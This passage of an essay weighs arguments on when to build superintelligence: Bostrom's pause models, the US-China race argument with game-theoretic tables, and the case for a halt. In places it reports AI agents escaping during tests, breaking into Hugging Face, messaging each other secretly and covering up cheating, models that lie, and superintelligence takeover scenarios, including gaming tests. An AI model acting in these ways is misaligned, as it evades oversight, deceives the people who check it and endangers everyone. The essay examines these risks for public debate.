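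In Bostrom's model, the best time to pause is just after AGI arrives and before companies deploy it widely. If AGI existed today and carried a 20 per cent risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. Bostrom also considers a scenario where AGI would normally take ten years and the risk starts at 20 per cent, but people can choose how quickly to reach it. The best plan is then to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", where the harbor is AGI and the berth is wide deployment.

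He adds that nobody should fix the length of the pause in advance. Developers should test the system repeatedly, launch soon if it passes and hold it back if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. The tests in the model are crude, though, and while they can usually detect a terrible system, they cannot reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

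The safety windfall is plausible, but Bostrom assumed its size. His plan also depends on someone being able to stop in time. He thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, which is not long enough for a 1.3-year pause. A pause longer than that lead would need an agreement between companies or governments, and he lists many ways such a pause could backfire. Rushing to AGI would leave less time to negotiate that agreement. The model also places all the danger at launch, although a system could escape during testing, as the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest.

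### Other ways to live longer

Medicine might extend life without superintelligence. DaystarEld, a contributor to LessWrong, objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is and that his main tables treat the chance as almost zero. Bostrom does calculate how such medical progress would change the best pause if AGI existed today and carried a 50 per cent risk. If doctors had already brought death rates down to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with half the discount rate. He also suggests that waiting 50 years might make sense if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years.

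DaystarEld's objection is fair, because Bostrom models safety work in far more detail than the medicine that could change his conclusion. In reply to readers, Bostrom has said that longevity medicine has progressed slowly, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If so, the best policy for people alive today could be to develop medical AI quickly and superintelligence slowly.

The models also leave out futures that are worse than death. The formula requires q0 and q1 to be positive, so a successful launch always leaves people with lives worth living. But a small group that controlled superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. People who take this possibility seriously should accept less risk than the formula allows.

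### Who gains and who loses

An average can hide how a policy distributes its benefits. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die in the launch. So in the simple model, a 90 per cent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 90 per cent of people, if the survivors live for 1,400 years in both cases. Almost everyone would condemn killing nine people in ten so that the tenth could live longer. The gamble may be even worse, because it would probably end humanity.

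Bostrom has replied that the go/no-go model shows only when life expectancy rises, not whether the risk is acceptable. He also thinks that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. These replies are reasonable, but in making them he concedes that life expectancy alone cannot settle whether to launch.

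The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so that person loses almost nothing by waiting a year. An 80-year-old with a one-in-twenty chance of dying within the year would want a year's delay only if it cut a 20 per cent risk to about 16 per cent. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch. He argues that theories of justice that give extra weight to the worst off favour an even earlier launch.

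Bostrom considers a view that favours waiting, which he calls the "full cup". On this view it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and a successful one would be worth less. He rejects this view because he thinks people confuse a long life with the illness and loneliness that often come with old age today. He cites a 1998 study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues, who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. This suggests that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's life to do so.

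### What people want besides a long life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that people want what the models maximise. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people might change their answers after thinking about such a strange choice. But Bostrom does not show that people would accept the gamble either.

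Bostrom thinks people's concern for others roughly cancels out, since grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want an earlier one to save their parents. Häggström replies that this covers only concern for people who are already alive. He cares about future generations, and the calculation leaves out that concern even though he exists now. A person-affecting view that counted what existing people want, as well as how long they live, could therefore support more caution than Bostrom's models do.

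In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader made a similar point, adding that people may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that AI could help with this by explaining things better. He said the wish for humanity to continue belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had not done.

Häggström's strongest criticism is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree might be asking too much, since nobody could then ever build superintelligence, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes the omission more striking, since a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission. When a reader raised a related objection, Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision and that an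 analysis of the risks could inform it. But humanity is not a single patient, and even after a majority vote, the people who voted against the launch would face the same danger as everyone else.

Bostrom told readers that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more complex view, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the paper's stated limits a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first while postponing the other. Philosophers often learn a lot by working out what a view implies without endorsing it. But Bostrom states the comparison with surgery without making it conditional on the person-affecting view, and readers can easily repeat it as advice.

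### Counting people who do not exist yet

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist in the future, and reached a very different conclusion. He estimated that a civilisation spread across many galaxies could support more than 10^23 lives. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, and Bostrom calculated that reducing its risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

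Delay is not always safer on the impersonal view, because something else, such as an engineered pandemic, could destroy humanity during the wait. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all other dangers combined. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against dangers that build up every year. Binder was surprised to find that a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

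The two views can lead to very different launch dates. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity each year, superintelligence would end those dangers, and the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who wanted only to maximise humanity's chance of survival would wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI was just under 1 per cent. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's simplest model for existing people puts the launch after eight months, at a risk of 18.6 per cent.

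Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, which aims to automate work, defends putting people alive today first. He argues that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years, and hardly anyone would support a devastating war for its expected benefits in the distant future.

Barnett also thinks that "Astronomical Waste" applies much better to an asteroid than to AI. A large enough asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, but AI systems that destroyed humanity could then build their own civilisation and spread through space. He thinks this would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today but would not destroy all the value of the future, so he weighs the people AI might kill against the people it might save.

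Barnett would still accept a one-year delay that reduced the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one. The figures support both judgements if all that matters is how many living people die. At current rates, about 62 million people die in a year, while a ten-point reduction in extinction risk prevents about 820 million deaths on average. Over ten years, about 620 million people die, while a one-point reduction prevents about 82 million deaths. Barnett favours acceleration because he thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would do little to reduce the risk. He points out that aeroplanes, cars and anaesthesia became safer mostly because people used them and fixed the problems they found.

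Barnett's argument about unpredictability is weaker than it looks. If humanity died out, there would certainly be no humans later, even though the distant effects of most policies are hard to foresee. Nobody knows whether the members of an AI civilisation would be conscious or what they would value, so nobody knows whether it could make up for the loss. Much of the case for speed also depends on superintelligence soon ending ageing, which is hard to forecast too. Barnett's practical claim about delay matters more. If the risk is around 20 per cent and a year's delay reduces it by less than about half a percentage point, people alive today lose expected years of life by waiting.

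### When AI makes people richer

The economist Charles Jones compares economic growth with the risk of extinction in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In his model, AI makes people richer but has a constant chance of causing extinction each year, and a planner decides how many years to keep using it. Bostrom notes that this decision depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility and often write as γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

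In a simplified version of the model, AI increases consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year. People initially value a year of life at six times their annual consumption, and this multiple rises as they get richer. The planner should stop using AI when the multiple reaches ten, because the 1 per cent risk of extinction then cancels out the benefit of 10 per cent more consumption.

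| Curvature of utility (γ) | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | About 55 times higher | About 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | About 57% higher | About 4% |

With γ at 2, people soon have most of what they want, so further growth is not worth a serious risk to their lives. But if AI also lowers death rates, the planner can accept a much larger total risk, because the benefit is then longer life rather than more consumption. Accelerationists can therefore justify much more danger if they can credibly promise cures as well as prosperity.

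### Precise answers from guessed inputs

These calculations typically go wrong by giving precise answers based on guesses. Bostrom's tables include recommended waits of 3.1 days and 825 years, but nobody has measured the probability of catastrophe or how quickly safety work lowers it. The discount rate is partly a value judgement, and it can change the answer completely. If the risk is 50 per cent and safety work lowers it by 1 per cent a year, the best delay is zero with no discounting, 3 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, 29 years at 3 per cent and 56 years at 5 per cent.

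Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. The models are more useful for showing what people need to find out, above all how much safer a year of delay would make AI. Anyone who quotes a best launch date should also say how much it changes under other reasonable guesses. For example, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and future years count in full, the best delay is zero when safety work lowers the risk by 1 per cent a year, but 9.4 years when the rate is 10 per cent.

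## The argument that a rival will not slow down

Bostrom's calculations ask when humanity should launch superintelligence, as if one decision-maker could choose the date. In practice several companies and at least two powerful governments influence it, and a country that waits may only let another launch first. This gives even people who fear AI a reason to build it quickly:

1. A rival will keep developing AI whatever we do.
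2. The first to build superintelligence will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else.
3. The rival's victory would be worse than ours.
4. So we must not slow down.

The argument doesn't require AI to be safe or even desirable. Someone who wishes nobody had invented AI could still accept all three premises. In American politics the rival is nearly always China.

### Who makes the argument

Trump used this argument in September to reject the calls for a slowdown. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. By November the line had become "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for all AI, not only the systems in premise 2.

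Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who leads the American side in talks with China, said in November that "we must stay ahead" and that American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that month, Trump said he opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", a remark quoted at length in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Trump has also said he would accept "reasonable" rules, but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. His government therefore allows for some regulation but rejects a slower pace.

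In June 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser, said Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind American ones. That November Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the race. He then issued a statement saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that America had to win by "racing ahead". Huang also wants Nvidia, which would profit from the sales, to sell chips in China so that developers there depend on American technology.

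The argument predates this administration. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake, and a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Amodei also accepts premise 3, though he and Trump disagree about what follows from it. In his essay calling for a slowdown, he warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world".

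### A game between two states

Even if all three premises are true, racing could add more danger than it removes, and the argument does not compare the two. An invented game can show when racing adds more.

Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. A state that races alone gains 10. If both race, each gains 5, and if both hold back, each gains 6. A state that holds back while the other races gains nothing and still bears the risk the other creates. In a catastrophe, each state loses L = 100. The probability of catastrophe is q if one state races and p if both do.

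| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | −qL |
| Race | 10 − qL | 5 − pL |

If q is 2 per cent and p is 4 per cent, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. It yields 8 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of −2 if the rival races. So both states race and get 1 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who make the race argument usually have it in mind, but other values of q and p can produce different games.

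| q | p | If the other holds back | If the other races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | Hold back 6, race 8 | Hold back −2, race 1 | Race |
| 5% | 8% | Hold back 6, race 5 | Hold back −5, race −3 | Copy the other |
| 5% | 12% | Hold back 6, race 5 | Hold back −5, race −7 | Hold back |
| 3% | 9% | Hold back 6, race 7 | Hold back −3, race −4 | Do the opposite |

Racing is the better choice against a restrained rival only if q is below 4 per cent, and against a racing rival only if joining in raises the risk by less than five percentage points. So someone can be very afraid of AI and still want to race. If q were 30 per cent and p were 32 per cent, a state facing a determined racer would do slightly better by racing, because nearly all the danger would exist anyway. But that state should badly want an agreement, since the outcome would be worth −27 to it if both raced and 6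 if both held back.

When each state does best by copying the other, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. At 5 and 8 per cent, a state should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too.

The value of winning matters as much as the risks. In the first row of the table, if winning alone were worth 7 instead of 10, racing against a restrained rival would yield only 5, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. Premise 3 has a narrower effect. Suppose a state that held back while its rival raced would lose a further 5, because the winner would dominate it. Racing against a racer would then be the better choice as long as it added less than ten points of risk. Racing against a restrained rival would be no more attractive than before, so fear of a rival's victory gives a state a reason to match its rival's speed but not to exceed it.

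### The case that racing harms even the winner

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against a country's own interest. They define racing as a policy that aims above all to reach AGI before anyone else. A racing state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. It hopes to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world.

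The analysis starts from the prisoner's dilemma and changes its payoffs three times. Only the ranking of the payoffs in each row matters.

| | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' own view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

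The first change reflects several separate dangers. A misaligned system could seize power, or a small group could misuse an aligned one. Disruptions could accumulate until institutions broke down, and competition could lead people to hand over more and more decisions to machines. A country that expected its rival to gain permanent dominance would have a reason to attack first, and AI might make such an attack more tempting by locating the submarines that guarantee nuclear retaliation. Solving alignment would remove only the first of these dangers. Racing also makes alignment harder to solve, because if companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to study each one. Testing is also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a test shows that its model is dangerous.

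The second change concerns premise 2. A country might need a large lead to gain dominance, and a large lead is hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five levels of security, on which AI companies reach level two or three. Only the highest level would reliably stop a well-funded state from stealing a model. A rival that feared defeat could also sabotage or bomb a data centre. A leader might still move beyond its rivals' reach if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, but it would also be more likely to lose control of them, and premise 2 assumes that the first country to build superintelligence can control it.

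These are good reasons for a would-be winner to hesitate, but they do not make holding back the better choice. After the second change, racing and holding back are equally good against a rival that holds back, and racing is still better against one that races. The conclusion therefore depends on the third change, which assumes that countries can agree on limits, check each other's compliance and punish cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War, but they do not estimate how likely such cooperation is today.

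Even in the last row, a state does better by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. They take no position on what to do about a rival who would race regardless. Their reply directly challenges the words "whatever we do" in premise 1. It is plausible, since a government has more to fear when it sees its competitor racing, but they support it by reasoning about incentives rather than with cases in which one side's restraint slowed the other.

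They also consider deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. They leave open whether it is wise. If developers became good at stopping hackers and spies, the only credible threat left would be a missile strike.

### When a pause serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model and concludes that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's self-interest. Dung is one of its seven authors, so the two papers are not independent. Two others work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

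In the model, a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe with a probability of 15 per cent, while a state that wins after pausing causes none. Racing improves a state's chance of winning. C measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is, and W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). P is the rival's chance of winning if both follow the same policy. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

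C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

If the rival races, a state should still pause when

C > (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1

B is the speed gained by racing. It equals 0.15/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two equally capable states (P = 1/2), the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause with a pausing rival if C exceeds | Pause even if the rival races if C exceeds |
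|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If they think it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each should copy the other, and above 8.9 both should pause. The second threshold is much higher because joining a race adds little danger in this model. A lone racer wins about 82 per cent of the time, which puts the risk of catastrophe at 12 per cent, and a second racer raises that risk only to 15 per cent.

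The results differ when one state is far ahead. Suppose the winner takes everything, σ is 0.1 and the leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning. The weaker state should race as long as C is below 3.9, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent. Opponents of a slowdown warn about exactly this case, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, but in the model the leader should pause even if the other state races.

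The 15 per cent figure is open to dispute. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which 38 to 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But those surveys covered advanced AI in general, not how much of the danger comes from racing. The model also ties the speed a state gains to the risk it runs. If a state could gain the same speed at a 2 per cent risk, the thresholds in the first row would rise to about 18 and 84. Someone who thinks extinction is thousands of times worse than losing a race would still pause, but someone who mainly fears a damaging accident would not.

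The pause in the formulas is also milder than a moratorium. One of the two states still wins when both pause, so "pausing" means building superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety. Under a real ban nobody would win, and the temptation to break the ban might be greater.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Their game has one round and two players, and they expect more countries would make a pause less likely. They also treat each state as a single rational actor, although politicians facing an election may prefer a quick gain to a safer future.

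Their claim that governments increasingly fear losing control is less convincing. They cite opinion polls, open letters, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and several countries' AI safety institutes, but their examples of government action date from 2023 and 2024. In the model, leaders act on the cost they perceive, and Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the technology was "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements".

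### How far behind China is, and what it wants

American officials describe the gap with China differently. Trump says the United States is leading "by a lot". Bessent said that China was trying to build its own chip industry and was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Sacks estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind, and the White House put Chinese chips one to two years behind at the time. These statements may all be roughly true, because a country can have strong models and weak chips. But none of them is a measurement, and all come from people with a policy to defend.

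A large lead is an odd reason not to slow down, because the larger a country's lead, the more time it can spend on safety before anyone overtakes it. Fear of being overtaken is a much better reason to race when the two sides are close, which is also when the temptation to cut corners is strongest in Roussel and colleagues' model.

A rival can be close behind without racing towards superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in mid-2025 that no such race was under way. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies were letting anyone download their models, which would make little sense in a race for world domination. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its spending showed that it was racing towards AGI. That evidence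 is more than a year old, and American rhetoric, at least, has become more competitive since.

There is also evidence on the other side. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited the plan to argue that a ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". One company's plan does not show what the Chinese government wants, just as OpenAI's plans do not determine American policy. But Chinese companies could win a race even if their government did not intend one.

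China's chip purchases are ambiguous. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, and Bessent says they have ordered few. A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would presumably buy every good chip it could, but one preparing for a longer contest might accept a delay in order to stop depending on American suppliers.

In public, President Xi Jinping talks mostly about sharing AI. He told a conference in Shanghai in July that it should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. This could be sincere, a way to win customers from American companies, or both. Meanwhile, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI to help them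 decide faster than an enemy can. This is an arms competition, but one that does not require superintelligence.

### Beijing's reply and the dialogue with Washington

China responded to the American calls for pacing by accusing their supporters of fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global rules on AI. Amodei's wording probably made the reaction worse. He is the best-known advocate of a slowdown but also warns against a Chinese lead, so Beijing may see the proposal as another way to keep China behind.

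The two governments nonetheless agreed at a summit in May to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Vincent Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought the talks would also serve the United States by revealing something about China's progress and weaknesses. In September Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents, but he kept export controls on chips out of the talks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

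Days later both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council calls it an "AI Dialogue".

Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, nobody had yet said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gives 27 November as the date of the next round.

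Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and never to let AI take major military action by itself. Xi told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA notes that the military agreement does not appear in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. They have also not yet defined a major military action.

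None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent's department helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

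The dialogue therefore counts against the extreme view that China will not agree to anything about AI, but it is not evidence that China would agree to slow down. The announcements include no American offer to slow down if China does, so Beijing has not had to respond to one. The chip rules also weaken premise 1, because they make sense only if Washington's actions can affect how fast China advances.

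### Each side's speed as the other's reason

The race argument typically fails by becoming circular. Each country cites the other's speed as its reason for not slowing down, which gives the other the same reason. American officials make this argument openly. Chinese officials are more guarded, but a Chinese adviser who wanted more money for superintelligence could make the whole argument by quoting Trump, who has said that the winner takes all, that America intends to win and that he will not let anyone slow it down.

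The argument is also used against rules that have little to do with a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has cited competition with China in opposing restrictions on training AI with copyrighted material. Almost any rule takes a company some time or money to follow, so anyone who accepts the argument without limits can use it against almost any rule.

People who make the argument honestly can avoid this by saying what the rival would have to do before they would agree to slow down. If nothing would be enough, the rival's behaviour was never their real reason. They should also want accurate information about how fast the rival is moving, even if the rival turns out to be slower than they feared.

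The United States made this mistake with missiles. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American intelligence to estimate that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had built about as many long-range missiles.

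## The argument for halting the development of superintelligence

A race is worth running only if somebody can win it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can win a race to superintelligence, because the system would kill its builders along with everyone else. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the case for a general audience. In outline:

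1. Developers train modern AI instead of designing it, so they cannot set its goals precisely.
2. A superintelligence with goals unlike ours would have a reason to displace humanity and the means to do it.
3. If the first attempt went wrong, nobody would get a second.
4. So nobody should build superintelligence.

The book limits its claim to AI built "using anything remotely like current techniques", so the halt it argues for would end if people learned how to give a superintelligence the goals they intended.

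### Goals that nobody wrote

Training a large model adjusts its weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them or more. Engineers can copy and inspect the weights, but they cannot find the ones that make up a goal and replace it with another. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants. Evolution produced people who love sweet food and use contraception, and nobody could have predicted either just from knowing what evolution favoured.

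MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), adds that developers have failed at much easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into breaking their makers' rules, and some models cheat at tasks and lie about it.

An obvious objection is that today's chatbots mostly do what people ask and seem to understand human values quite well. Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in AI safety, thinks models inherit some virtue by learning to imitate humans. Zvi rejects this view in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, calling it "at best highly misleading". Imitation is also only the first stage of training. Developers then reward models for completing tasks, which can teach them to succeed by methods a decent person would avoid.

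In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, passed each other messages in secret and covered up their cheating. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* raises a different objection, that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition. That may be right, but premise 1 doesn't require volition or consciousness, just as a chess program doesn't need to want anything in the human sense to take your queen.

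The evidence clearly supports the premise that developers can't set an AI's goals precisely, but it doesn't show how far a superintelligence's goals would be from the intended ones. People might be able to live with a small error. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a powerful enough system would magnify small errors, because as it rearranged the world to suit almost any other goal, it would have no particular reason to preserve the air, food and temperature that humans need.

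### Motive and means

A superintelligence could have reason to kill people even if it did not hate them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and humans would compete for the energy and could try to switch the system off. They could also build a rival superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues give as one reason the first might kill them. A superintelligence could find flaws in software, steal money, persuade people to work for it and eventually build machines to replace those people. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which of these methods it would choose, but they expect it to win, much as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without being able to predict the champion's moves.

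In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, Shapira questions Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who used to identify with e/acc. Narayanan expects AI to start improving itself within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that no single system can take control of the future because there will be many AI systems and somebody has to pay for every data centre.

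Competition between AI systems might well stop any one of them from taking everything, but it would not necessarily protect humans. European empires fought one another for centuries, and this seldom helped the people whose land they fought over. Narayanan also gives a 5 per cent chance that silicon will replace every human body by 2050, an outcome many people would call doom.

The chess comparison also has a weakness, because a chess program can work everything out by calculation, while a system building a new weapon or factory would need experiments, materials and time, and people might notice. Premise 2 is therefore doubtful for a system slightly better than the best experts and hard to deny for one far beyond human ability, so much depends on how quickly AI gets from the first level to the second. In November, after a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research, the alignment researcher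 Paul Christiano saw a "material risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to Zvi's *AI #194*. Zvi thought people had changed their forecasts too much because of the report, though he also took the danger seriously.

### Only one attempt

Engineers normally learn from failure, as Barnett's examples of aeroplanes and anaesthesia illustrate. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this method works only if people survive the failures. Developers can test systems that are too weak to take over, but those tests cannot show what the systems would do if they were able to. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it ended.

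The main alternative is for companies to build AI systems clever enough to do alignment research and help make their successors safe. Scher and colleagues think this might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would pose the danger that the research was meant to remove. There might still be a middle range in which AI is good enough to do the research but too weak to take over. Bostrom's hope for rapid safety progress once AGI arrives depends on that range, but nobody knows whether it exists or how long AI would stay in it.

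The claim in the book's title depends on all three premises. Suppose someone thinks each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all three hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, they would need to be more than 98 per cent sure of each one. Well-informed people give very different probabilities. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). Alexander puts the chance of doom at 25 per cent.

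### When one chance in ten is enough

None of these people has to be right for a halt to make sense. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 per cent, and they think that is already unacceptable. An argument from consent can start from the same figure:

1. Building superintelligence would carry about a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.
2. That risk would fall on billions of people whom nobody has asked.
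3. Nobody may impose such a risk on others without their consent.
4. So developers should stop until the public agrees to go ahead.

A person can accept all of this and still expect AI to turn out well. The argument also fits how governments treat other dangers. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators require strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than an AI catastrophe and would kill millions of times fewer people.

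The 10 per cent figure is open to challenge, since as few as 38 per cent of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey put the risk that high. But the argument hardly changes at 5 per cent, or even at 1 per cent, which would still mean about 80 million deaths on average.

The argument from consent can also count against a halt, since someone with an incurable illness has not agreed to wait for a cure. The usual reply is that endangering people is worse than failing to rescue them. For example, a doctor must not test a risky drug on the neighbours without their consent, even to save a larger number of patients. But a government that halts AI is not only failing to rescue people, because it also uses force to stop developers who are trying to help. The argument therefore gives the public a strong claim to make the decision, but it does not settle what the public should decide.

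Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polls in which 67 per cent of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent say too slowly. Four in five want to keep safety rules even if they slow development. This is strong support for caution, but people who accept slower progress might not accept a halt that could last for decades.

Anyone who uses the consent argument also has to show that a halt would reduce the danger. Someone who expects a ban to fail or cause a war could agree that the present risk is intolerable and still oppose the ban.

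### The 2025 statement and Krueger's moratorium

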